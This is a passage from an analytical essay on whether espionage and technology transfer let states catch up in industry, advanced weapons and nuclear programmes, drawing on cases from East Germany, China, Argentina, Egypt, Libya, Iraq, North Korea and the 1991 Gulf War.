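East German engineers had reverse engineered the IBM 360, the standard mainframe computer of the 1960s, and by 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Electronics then received most of the Stasi's attention, yet West German electronics firms went from being 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spying the figure would have reached 6.6. The spies prevented a much worse decline, but they could not close the gap in a field that was changing so quickly. According to Macrakis, the effort stalled when East Germany tried to make its own advanced memory chips.

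Espionage was very cheap for what it produced. ITIF estimates a return of more than 500 to 1, based on a programme that cost €11 million and brought €5.8 billion in benefits. The true return was lower, because the €11 million leaves out what factories spent turning the information into products.

East Germany's government was unaccountable but capable. It had an educated workforce, large industrial firms and a bureaucracy that could send a factory's request to an informant abroad and return the answer. The results therefore show that an autocracy can profit from theft, but a state with few engineers would probably resemble the industries in which spying had no effect. That is an inference from differences between industries within one country, and nobody seems to have a comparable archive from a poorer one.

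### What the victim loses

The Stasi's reports had no detectable effect on West German productivity, presumably because East and West German firms hardly competed for customers. When firms sell in the same market, the victim's loss from theft may be larger than the thief's gain.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, 80 per cent of which benefited China. Within five years of a successful theft, the targeted firm's revenue and research spending had fallen about 40 per cent below the levels the economists would have expected without it. To check that spies had not picked firms already in trouble, they also looked at failed attempts. In one, police arrested an employee of the paint company Valspar before he could deliver its secrets to a competitor's office in Shanghai. Firms targeted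 in failed attempts showed no such decline.

American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60 per cent over ten years, but Chinese exports in those industries did not rise overall. Kao and Tadepalli conclude that Chinese firms could not capture the full advantage that the theft had created. Sixty per cent is a very large fall to attribute to particular thefts, and it is harder to believe than the result for individual firms. Spies may have concentrated on industries in which American exports were about to fall anyway, and the thefts that are prosecuted or reported in newspapers are probably the more serious ones.

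Theft may shrink a rich country's lead even when the copier learns little, provided the copier has firms that can compete with the rich country's. The rich country's firms might then earn less and so do less research. China has many such competitors, but a government without exporters could steal the same files and do little commercial damage.

### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that the latecomer's advantage in advanced weapons has mostly disappeared. Their first evidence is the number of parts in a combat aircraft, which rose from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even more, from about 1,000 lines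 of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

Copying such a machine takes more absorptive capacity than it once did, and of a more specialised kind. During the First World War, car makers could build aircraft and tanks in their existing factories, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Modern weapons need a precision that civilian factories rarely achieve. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin of a stealth aircraft can make it visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers from the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

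Even a country with the right factories lacks the tacit knowledge. Engineers settle thousands of details by testing and judgement, and often cannot explain afterwards why one choice works and another fails. Gilli and Gilli's best example is the United States' struggle to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made in the 1980s and needed again to refurbish its nuclear warheads. Few records of the production process remained and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

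This knowledge is also spread across large organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft in the 1970s, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A spy who recruits one engineer gets a small fraction of what the group knows. AI models are different from weapons, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the working model and not just its plans.

Copying is still possible, but Gilli and Gilli claim that a copier can no longer catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost or in a fraction of the time.

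### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

They test the argument by comparing Imperial Germany's attempt to match a British battleship with China's attempt to match an American fighter.

Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. She was faster and better protected than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them, which made every navy's existing fleet obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval chief, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, had opposed larger ships and obstructed research on the turbines that drove them. Yet Germany produced comparable ships within three to five years, making little use of what it knew about the British design. By 1910–11 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches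 of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

China had far more help. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also acquired an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999 and hired former employees of Western aerospace companies. It wanted to match the F-22, which the United States put into service in 2005. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, and the F-22 had taken about as long.

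Gilli and Gilli argue that the J-20 was still inferior in 2017. Its sides and rear were too visible to radar, and the small wings near its nose made the front more visible too. The engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing combat aircraft engines, and the one it wanted for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines that were too weak to keep the aircraft supersonic without afterburners, which burn fuel very quickly.

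The savings were also modest. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and describe the difference as a cost advantage of 14 to 20 per cent. Those estimates imply a larger advantage of 16 to 30 per cent, but the J-20 is a less capable aircraft.

With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the weapon's growing complexity from the effect of how far behind the copier started, and their article does not fully solve this problem. In 1906 German shipyards were inexperienced, but Krupp's steel and the German chemical industry were among the best in the world, and the navy drew on both for armour and propellant. In the late 1990s China's experience of making combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Given Glitz and Meyersson's results, Germany should have learned faster than China even if battleships and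 fighters had been equally complex.

Japan is better evidence on this point because it tried to match foreign weapons twice and was closer to the technological frontier the second time. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-made ships, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, but the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

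### Objections to the comparison

In *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's article in the journal that had published it. Horowitz had earlier written that copying specific technologies is not difficult, and that it matters more whether armed forces can reorganise around them. Gilli and Gilli argue partly against that view. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Horowitz's claim works well for rifles and many missiles, while Gilli and Gilli's works best for jet engines and submarines.

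In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, published in The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley argued that the battleship *Dreadnought* mainly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He suggested precision-guided munitions as a better modern equivalent to *Dreadnought*, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth. He added that many industrial countries are capable of building cruise and ballistic missiles. Whether they do so depends largely on their governments' choices.

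Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and that naval shipbuilding was the aerospace industry of its time. Several of the ship's components were new or still under development. They also argued that the F-22 improved on earlier stealth aircraft and engines, so the two cases are more alike than Farley allowed. This fairly defends their claim that the most advanced weapons have become harder to copy. But it does not answer Farley's other point, because a rival does not always need the most advanced weapon. Gilli and Gilli accept that some of the missiles China could use against American forces are comparatively cheap and simple.

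### Licences, purchases and hired teachers

Farley also objected that Western analysts pay too much attention to hacking. A state may learn more by building a weapon jointly with a willing seller than by stealing the design, because the seller's engineers can pass on their tacit knowledge.

China's experience gives some support to this. Russia licensed China to produce the Su-27 fighter, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it and make key materials. In 2004 China broke the agreement and began making its own version, the J-11. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flight hours, compared with four hundred for the Su-27. So China had learned under the licence to produce most of the aircraft, but not a reliable engine. In 2016 it bought 24 heavily upgraded derivatives of the Su-27.

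*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano 2019) describes how China's defence industry tries to turn foreign technology into its own. It imports a system, studies how it works, learns to make it at home and then develops an improved version. Chinese planners call the last stage "re-innovation". They drew on the experience of Japan and South Korea, whose firms had signed "know-how" contracts that gave them blueprints, access to foreign factories and exchanges of staff. Export controls are much tighter on weapons than on civilian technology, which is one reason China also steals.

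Cheung and colleagues think foreign technology, together with China's growing ability to absorb it, did more for the country's defence industry than higher spending or reform. Their account makes it hard to treat copying and domestic capacity as rival explanations, because an industry that has learned from one purchase or theft gains more from the next.

Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment, which judged that stolen Western technology could save the Soviet Union up to two years on a weapons project at an advanced stage of research and up to five years on one at an earlier stage. Those are substantial savings in an arms race. But the Soviet defence industry was still falling further behind in the same period, even though it had thousands of research projects ready to use what spies supplied.

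### China's fighters since 2019

In 2019, in the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli wrote that the United States was still unrivalled in stealth. Their original article had predicted that China would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon". China has since progressed further than the article suggested in its more pessimistic passages about China's prospects.

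Engines are the clearest test. According to 19FortyFive, a defence news site, the Chinese WS-10 engine now powers the J-20, China's main stealth fighter, which can fly supersonic without afterburners. Public claims about Chinese engines are often unreliable, and this one does not show that the WS-10 matches the F-22's engine. But China no longer seems to need Russian engines for the J-20. China also flew two new tailless combat aircraft in December 2024, and in September 2025 its state media showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier with an electromagnetic catapult.

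Theft probably helped China develop the J-20 stealth fighter. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues from his correspondence and from changes in the J-20's design that China used what it stole, though it acknowledges that people in the Pentagon and the aviation industry still dispute this. James Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official cited in The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter*, believes that espionage saved China time and money on the aircraft.

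The timing, however, suggests that domestic capacity accounts for most of the recent progress. China had its fifty terabytes of American data by 2011, but its engine makers struggled for years afterwards. They improved after spending many billions of dollars and learning from their failures. The tailless aircraft are even harder to attribute to copying, since no air force had a tailless fighter in service. Chinese designers may still have used stolen research for both the engines and the aircraft, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

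Gilli and Gilli were largely right about why copying is difficult but somewhat too pessimistic about what the copier gains. The J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, more than twice the five-year delay between richer and poorer buyers in Hariri and Wingender's data. That lead was valuable, but China used the time to build an industry that can now develop its own aircraft. The difficulty of copying may therefore stop protecting a leading country once the copier can design its own technology.

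Matching the aircraft may also be easier than matching the skill needed to use it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, describes stealth as a combination of engineering, mission planning and operational experience that American forces have built up over four decades. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports the analyst Ecklebe's view that Chinese experts put too much weight on the technology. That emphasis has also led China to invest heavily in sensors that might detect stealth aircraft. If the sensors work, they would reduce the American advantage without China having to build an equal fighter.

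### When weaker states hired the designers

China is a poor guide to what a weakly governed state could do with the same stolen designs. Few such states have tried to make jet fighters, but some of those that did hired leading German aircraft designers after the Second World War, which was better than having stolen drawings. *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, by Sirrs, examines these programmes in Argentina, Egypt and India.

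Argentina under Juan Perón recruited Kurt Tank, who had designed one of Germany's best wartime fighters, and about sixty other German specialists. Britain supplied Rolls-Royce jet engines in partial payment of its war debts. The resulting aircraft, the Pulqui-II, first flew under power in June 1950 and was roughly comparable to the American F-86 and the Soviet MiG-15. Argentina therefore came close to the frontier of fighter design, at least with a prototype.

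Argentina's Pulqui II, a jet fighter designed by the German engineer Kurt Tank, never reached production. When Tank arrived, the government transferred most of the Argentine engineers with jet experience out of the project, so fewer of them could learn from him. It also paid for a competing fighter under another German designer and insisted on local parts, many of which were shoddy and caused delays. Perón used the aircraft in his 1951 re-election campaign, while the air force preferred to buy the F-86. Three prototypes crashed, export earnings fell, and a coup removed Perón in 1955. The air force chose the F-86 the following year.

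Egypt bought the plans and tooling for the HA-300, a supersonic fighter, from Spain and hired the aircraft's designer, Willy Messerschmitt. The Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner brought in about 250 German and Austrian specialists to develop the engine. The government sometimes paid salaries late. In 1963, President Gamal Abdel Nasser asked the Indian test pilot Kapil Bhargava about the aircraft. Bhargava called it an interesting research project that would never enter production. Nasser smiled, and Bhargava concluded that he wanted the aircraft mainly for its political effect. The HA-300 made 135 test flights before the programme ended in 1969. India's fighter, which Tank also designed, lacked an adequate engine.

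Sirrs chose three programmes that failed, so these cases do not show how often weaker states fail. Giving up also made sense for countries that could buy good fighters abroad for less. But all three countries had access to a visiting team of experts, Montgomery's preferred way of passing on know-how, and it was not enough. The governments of Argentina and Egypt could attract the experts but could not give them steady funding, a clear purpose or enough trained local colleagues, and a stolen blueprint would not have solved any of those problems.

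## Nuclear programmes in weak and capable states

Argentina and Egypt could abandon their home-made fighters and buy better ones abroad, but nobody sells nuclear weapons. Muammar Gaddafi tried to buy a finished bomb from China and failed, according to The New York Review of Books. A government that wants nuclear weapons has to acquire the technology in pieces and make it work at home, usually in secret and against the wishes of much richer states. Nuclear programmes are therefore a hard test of whether a poor or badly run country can use technology that others invented.

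### What money can buy

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either is most of the work. Natural uranium contains very little of the form used in weapons. Many recent programmes have tried to concentrate it with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed. Plutonium comes from uranium fuel used in a reactor. Once a country has one of these materials, it still has to make a device that explodes, and later one small enough for a missile.

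A government with money can buy uranium ore, machine tools, drawings, components and even complete centrifuges. But its staff have to keep large numbers of delicate machines running together for years, work out why some fail and make replacements. That takes tacit knowledge, which a supplier cannot ship with the equipment. The documents for sale may also be incomplete. Crail reports in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the plant designs Libya obtained from German companies in the mid-1980s left out the most sensitive parts.

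Even steps that outsiders consider easy can go wrong. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had already built one or two bombs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans points out in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely fizzled.

| Country | What it acquired, and from whom | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Bomb designs and technical reports, from spies in the American project | First test in 1949, four years after the first American one | A large arsenal |
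| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs stolen from a European company, and parts bought abroad | About ten years to a weapons capability; tests in 1998 | An arsenal |
| Libya | A Soviet research reactor; centrifuges and weapon documents from the Khan network | About 1970 to 2003 | No weapon and no enriched uranium |
| Iraq | A French reactor; equipment from Germany and elsewhere | 1981 to 1991 | No weapon and no weapons-grade uranium |
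| North Korea | Soviet training and a research reactor; a published British reactor design; centrifuges from the Khan network | At least twenty years to a first test in 2006 | Six tests by 2017, and long-range missiles |

### What spies gave the Soviet Union

Spies in the American wartime project passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet officials that the design was not an American trick. The United States also helped by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of its project, days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used the report as a list of problems to solve. The bomb they tested in August 1949 was a copy of the American one.

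The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems the better guess, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, but nobody can test it. Even a short delay might have mattered, since Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed his new bomb would keep the Americans out.

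Soviet scientists could use the stolen papers because they were already close to the frontier. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and before the German invasion its researchers had made much progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. Similarly, East German industries later profited most from espionage where they were least behind. The Soviet government was unaccountable but had enormous state capacity. Its success suggests that theft can bring a capable rival's weapon forward by a few years, but does not show what a low-capacity state could do with the same papers.

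### The Khan network

Pakistan started with much less. According to openDemocracy, Khan, the engineer who later supplied Libya, joined the European uranium-enrichment company Urenco around the time India defeated Pakistan in 1971, and became a spy while living in Europe. He brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. The Pakistani government gave him unusual power and freedom, partly because he demanded them and partly because his laboratory got results faster than the rival atomic energy commission.

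In April 1979 the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later claimed that his plant at Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982. The Independent Institute, describing a dossier by a London research institute, says Pakistan took ten years to get from Khan's theft to a weapons capability. That is quick for a poor country that was under military rule for much of the period. About half a dozen physicists with rather primitive computers designed the device.

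Khan had built a network of suppliers to buy parts for Pakistan, and he began using it to sell to others. The New World, a British magazine, reports that in 1987 he offered Iran his stolen designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million, and that Iran built its first enrichment machines from them. North Korea paid Pakistan in ballistic missile technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. Laufer (2005) warns in a chronology of Khan's career that nobody outside the network knows everything it sold.

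The best-documented customer is Libya, because it opened its records to inspectors after giving up its programme in December 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors, Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984. Libya turned the offer down after a Libyan official judged that the technology demanded more scientific and industrial capacity than the country had. A foreign expert Libya had already hired worked with its technicians until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge.

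Libya went back to Khan anyway, and in 1997 it received twenty assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. In October 2000 its technicians successfully tested a single machine, then began to link machines into three small groups. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. By then it had also ordered a more advanced model, eventually asking for 10,000. Khan's network used manufacturers and shippers in 13 countries to fill the order. Libya also received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, but the IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on them and concluded that the country could not have made the components.

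*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) explains why so little came of Libya's efforts. Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, interviewed Libyan officials and wrote a history of the Libyan and Iraqi programmes. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s. Libya trained too few scientists, and they often did not come to work, but the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had no replacements. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Technicians left some expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet research reactor because nobody could filter the cooling water properly.

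The centrifuges that arrived in 1997 are a fairer test of what Libya could do than the 10,000 advanced ones. Libya had the 1997 machines for five years and never finished linking even a small group. Parts for the advanced centrifuges began arriving in quantity only in December 2002, none of the rotating parts ever came, and in October 2003 Western governments seized a shipment on its way to Libya. American intelligence agencies knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought, but they were less successful at judging how well Libya could use it.

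### North Korea's long preparation

North Korea got similar starting equipment from the same supplier. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that the network had sent it about two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with 2,000 centrifuges. It had more time than Libya, and help from Pakistan continued for several years, but these advantages can hardly explain the whole difference. North Korea also needed factories that could make the additional centrifuges.

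Those factories are central to how *North Korea's nuclear and missile programs* (Haggard and Cheung, 2021) explains the country's success. The paper calls the North Korean system "authoritarian mobilization". The leadership picks a few programmes and gives them the country's best people and heavy industry for decades, while trading companies and spies look for whatever the country cannot make.

North Korea began preparing long before it had any prospect of a bomb. It founded its main university in 1946 and an engineering university two years later. Kim Il Sung, the country's first leader, personally directed a census of scientists across the peninsula and attracted or abducted some of them to teach in the North. From 1956 North Koreans took part in a Soviet-led nuclear research institute. In 1965 the Soviet Union completed a small research reactor for them, which they later enlarged without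 Soviet help. Between 1979 and 1986 they built a bigger one from an unclassified 1950s British design. Haggard and Cheung cite an estimate that between 9,000 and 15,000 people now work directly on nuclear weapons.

North Korea's missile programme developed in a similar way. Egypt supplied Soviet-designed Scud missiles, which North Korean engineers took apart and copied. Half of the first test flights, in 1984, failed. Within a few years North Korea was making as many as eight to ten missiles a month, some for export. The missile specialist Markus Schiller thinks this was too fast for copying alone and suspects hidden foreign help or purchases of old Soviet stock. In the 1990s North Korea also recruited as many as sixty Russian scientists. Foreigners may therefore deserve more credit than North Korea admits, but Libya also hired foreigners and had far fewer trained people to work with them.

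### Iraq and the quality of management

Iraq failed to build a nuclear weapon despite having capable physicists, oil money and large secret plants. Hymans blames its rulers' management, and he thinks the same fault ruins most nuclear programmes. All seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started one later, three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran had done neither.

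All six failures were among the later projects. That would happen only about once in a hundred times if early and late projects were equally likely to succeed, so chance is a poor explanation. Hymans points out that most of the early projects were in developed countries and most of the later ones in developing countries, but he does not think money was the main difference. China, for example, succeeded despite famine. He thinks developing countries more often lack a professional civil service that can keep politicians out of technical decisions. Scientists who work under threats and impossible deadlines stop cooperating, hide their problems and blame one another.

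Iraq is Hymans's leading example. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a secret weapons project. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, later took control of it. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long he would need to get the first machine running. The team head thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the machine's costly rotor cracked on its first test run. Carnegie Endowment (2013) adds in a review of Hymans's book that Kamel abruptly dropped the enrichment method Iraq had been developing in favour of centrifuges. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had still produced no weapons-grade uranium.

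Braut-Hegghammer gives almost the opposite account of Kamel. In her history, Saddam mostly left the scientists to run the programme themselves, and they did not always know what he wanted. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Kamel, and Saddam responded by giving Kamel the programme. Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose but never did so. He ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment in Germany and other countries, and the programme began to make some progress. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

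Hymans thinks politicians interfered too much, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks the state was too weak for its ruler to find and fix problems. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an extract from one of her articles, distinguishes Saddam, who split the Iraqi state into competing agencies, from Gaddafi, who dismantled the Libyan state. Saddam's approach left Iraq with some state capacity, which explains why Iraq got much further than Libya. Hymans's theory explains this less well because both rulers were overbearing.

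The disagreement matters for policy because Hymans concluded that foreign governments should mostly leave Iran's programme alone and let its leaders spoil it. But he accepts that a well-motivated team could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years using the equipment that inspectors found in Iraq. He doubts that Iraq's exhausted and divided scientists could have become such a team. He may be right, but the war came less than four years after Kamel's reorganisation, too soon to be confident that they would have failed.

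### How many states could do it

The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks technology stopped being the main obstacle decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help. He studied about twenty national programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with so few people and so little technology that many or most developing countries could arguably do the same.

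Kemp makes an exception for states that do not know how to run a research and development programme. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the study, he gives Libya and possibly Iraq as examples. He expects this lack of knowledge to stop only a small subset of the governments that try, while Hymans would expect it to stop most of them.

Hymans and Kemp reach such different conclusions partly because Hymans counts attempts to build a bomb, while Kemp counts centrifuge programmes, and most of the countries that had one never made weapons. A country with a working centrifuge also has much more to do before it has a plant that runs reliably, let alone a bomb. And the countries that start such programmes are probably more capable than those that never try. Kemp's examples include Italy and Sweden, whose success doesn't show what Mali or Chad could do.

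Kemp's evidence makes the Khan network look less important than its reputation. If an ordinary industrial country can develop a centrifuge itself, the customers who most needed Khan were also the least able to use what he sold. Iran and North Korea probably saved time by buying from him. Libya, which had failed to make a working centrifuge before it bought Khan's, got almost nothing for its money.

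### One strong programme in a weak state

North Korea is the hardest case for Hymans's theory, which predicts that heavy political pressure will damage a nuclear programme. North Korean scientists work for a dictatorship as frightening as Saddam's, and its rulers follow their work closely. Haggard and Cheung count 57 publicised visits by Kim Jong Un to nuclear and missile sites between 2012 and 2017, more than twice his father's annual rate. The programme was indeed slow, and Hymans called its results "measly" in an interview with The Diplomat (2012). But North Korea has since tested more powerful bombs and, in 2017, missiles that seemed able to reach the United States.

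Hymans could reply that North Korea's weapons scientists have more freedom than the country's politics suggests. Haggard and Cheung describe an organisation that takes risks and learns from its mistakes. Physicists on the Soviet bomb project had similar freedom. According to one story, when the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria complained that some of them were ideologically unreliable, Stalin told him to leave them alone, because "We can shoot them later." Holloway's research supports the broader claim that Soviet physicists kept a good deal of professional autonomy.

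This defence may be right, but outsiders know very little about working conditions in North Korean laboratories, so they infer the scientists' freedom largely from their success. A theory that treats every successful programme as well managed cannot be proved wrong. The same problem arises with "state capacity" if analysts call a state capable only once it has built a bomb.

The priority leaders gave the bomb may also explain why Iraq and Libya failed to build one and North Korea succeeded. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar there that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi had made the bomb his top priority. North Korea's leaders plainly did. Hymans objects that rulers lose interest because their programmes are going badly, and that France built its bomb with only tepid support from its politicians. Both points are fair, but France had so many scientists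 and engineers that it could build a bomb without its leaders' full commitment. A country with few of them has to pull them off other work.

These explanations are more compatible than their authors' disagreements suggest. Libya had too few trained people. Iraq had enough but could not organise them in time. North Korea and Pakistan also had enough, gave them an unusually large share of the country's resources and kept them on the same task for many years. Montgomery's account of North Korea suggests the best general lesson, which is that a weak state can have one strong programme. Analysts who rely on national measures of wealth or good government can therefore be badly surprised.

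Nuclear weapons suit this approach because the basic technology has hardly changed. In the simple growth model described earlier, a follower stays behind only because the frontier keeps moving. If the frontier's growth rate *g* is zero, then

*B*/*A* = *c*/(*c* + 0) = 1,

and any follower that learns at all will eventually catch up. How long it takes depends on *c*, the rate at which it takes up what others have made. At 0.5 per cent a year it would need about 140 years to close half the gap, but at 10 per cent it would need only seven. A ruler who protects one programme is in effect raising *c* for a few thousand people while the rest of the country stays where it was.

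The same programme would achieve much less in a fast-moving field. North Korea needed at least twenty years to make a crude version of a weapon first built in 1945, but the result was still a threat because nuclear weapons had not become obsolete. A fighter aircraft that took as long to develop would have been too outdated to threaten anyone.

### Sanctions, treaties and too few cases

Hymans counted 17 weapons projects, 16 of which had succeeded or failed when he wrote. Scholars devised their explanations knowing how each of those had ended, and several theories can fit so few cases equally well. The count also leaves out governments that considered building a bomb and decided they could not. If those were mostly weak states, the record makes weak states look more successful than they would be if they all tried.

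Even the length of a programme is uncertain. Historians have dated North Korea's decision to build a bomb to the 1960s, the 1970s and the late 1980s, so estimates of how long the work took range from about twenty years to more than forty. An agreement with the United States kept the country's main reactor shut from 1994 to 2003, which delayed the programme for reasons unrelated to bad management.

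The effects of international pressure are hard to separate from those of incompetence in the other cases too. Hymans argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, cannot explain the slowdown since 1970, because governments enforced its export controls seriously only from the 1990s. He is right about the timing, but he also accepts that the treaty closed the most direct routes to a bomb. A government that has to hide its work and buy through middlemen will make more mistakes than one that can order openly. Such obstacles probably hurt badly run states more than well-run ones, so export controls may have done most to stop the countries that were already least likely to succeed.

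Libya gave up its nuclear programme while senior figures still thought it could succeed. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, reports that in 2003 the head of the programme and one of Gaddafi's sons both believed they were five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she considers clearly unrealistic. The officials who wanted to abandon the programme persuaded Gaddafi largely by promising that the economy would recover once foreign governments lifted their sanctions on Libyan oil. Without sanctions, Libya might have kept buying equipment for another decade, but the programme's first thirty years give little reason to think Libya would have learned to use the equipment.

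## When better weapons win, and when having them is enough

Libya never had a working nuclear weapon, so its programme cannot show how useful one would have been. Many governments do get working weapons, usually older or worse than the leading country's. How much these help depends largely on whether they have to beat the better version in a fight.

### Better arms and victory in 103 wars

In the paper that introduced their arms data, Hariri and Wingender also examined 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They counted how many of the 29 technologies the attacker and its target had each adopted by the year before the war. They treated the side with more technologies as better armed and counted a draw as half a win.

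Attackers won 70 per cent of their wars overall, about 89 per cent when they had better arms than their target and about 50 per cent when they had worse. But better-armed states also tend to be bigger and richer, which could be why they won. When Hariri and Wingender accounted for which side had more people, industry and soldiers, the gap fell from 39 percentage points to 29. When they also accounted for whether a democracy was fighting an autocracy, it fell to 22, about the same as the advantage from greater size and industry.

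That estimate comes from only 103 wars. Its standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. Hariri and Wingender leave what they call "the thorny question of causality" for later work. Governments choose which wars to start, and one that attacks a better-armed neighbour probably has some other reason for confidence, such as a larger army or a distracted enemy. A poorly armed state that had not chosen when to fight would probably win less than half the time.

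The test also treats a state with one more technology than its enemy the same as a state with ten more. It does not measure how well either government could organise an army, so it cannot show whether badly run states get less out of the same weapons.

### The 1991 Gulf War

People who believe a technological lead can be decisive often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Situational Awareness, an essay on the race to build AI far more capable than people, points out that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. The essay puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years, in areas such as guided weapons, stealth and tank sights. It argues that a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI could be just as decisive,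 because AI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years.

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle explained the war differently. Most people had expected the coalition to win but were surprised that it lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967.

Biddle argues that better technology alone cannot explain this. American marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which detect warm objects through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did. In mock battles at an army training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tank almost always lost to a well-practised opponent simulating Iraq's T-72 tanks. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks also survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of those fought back.

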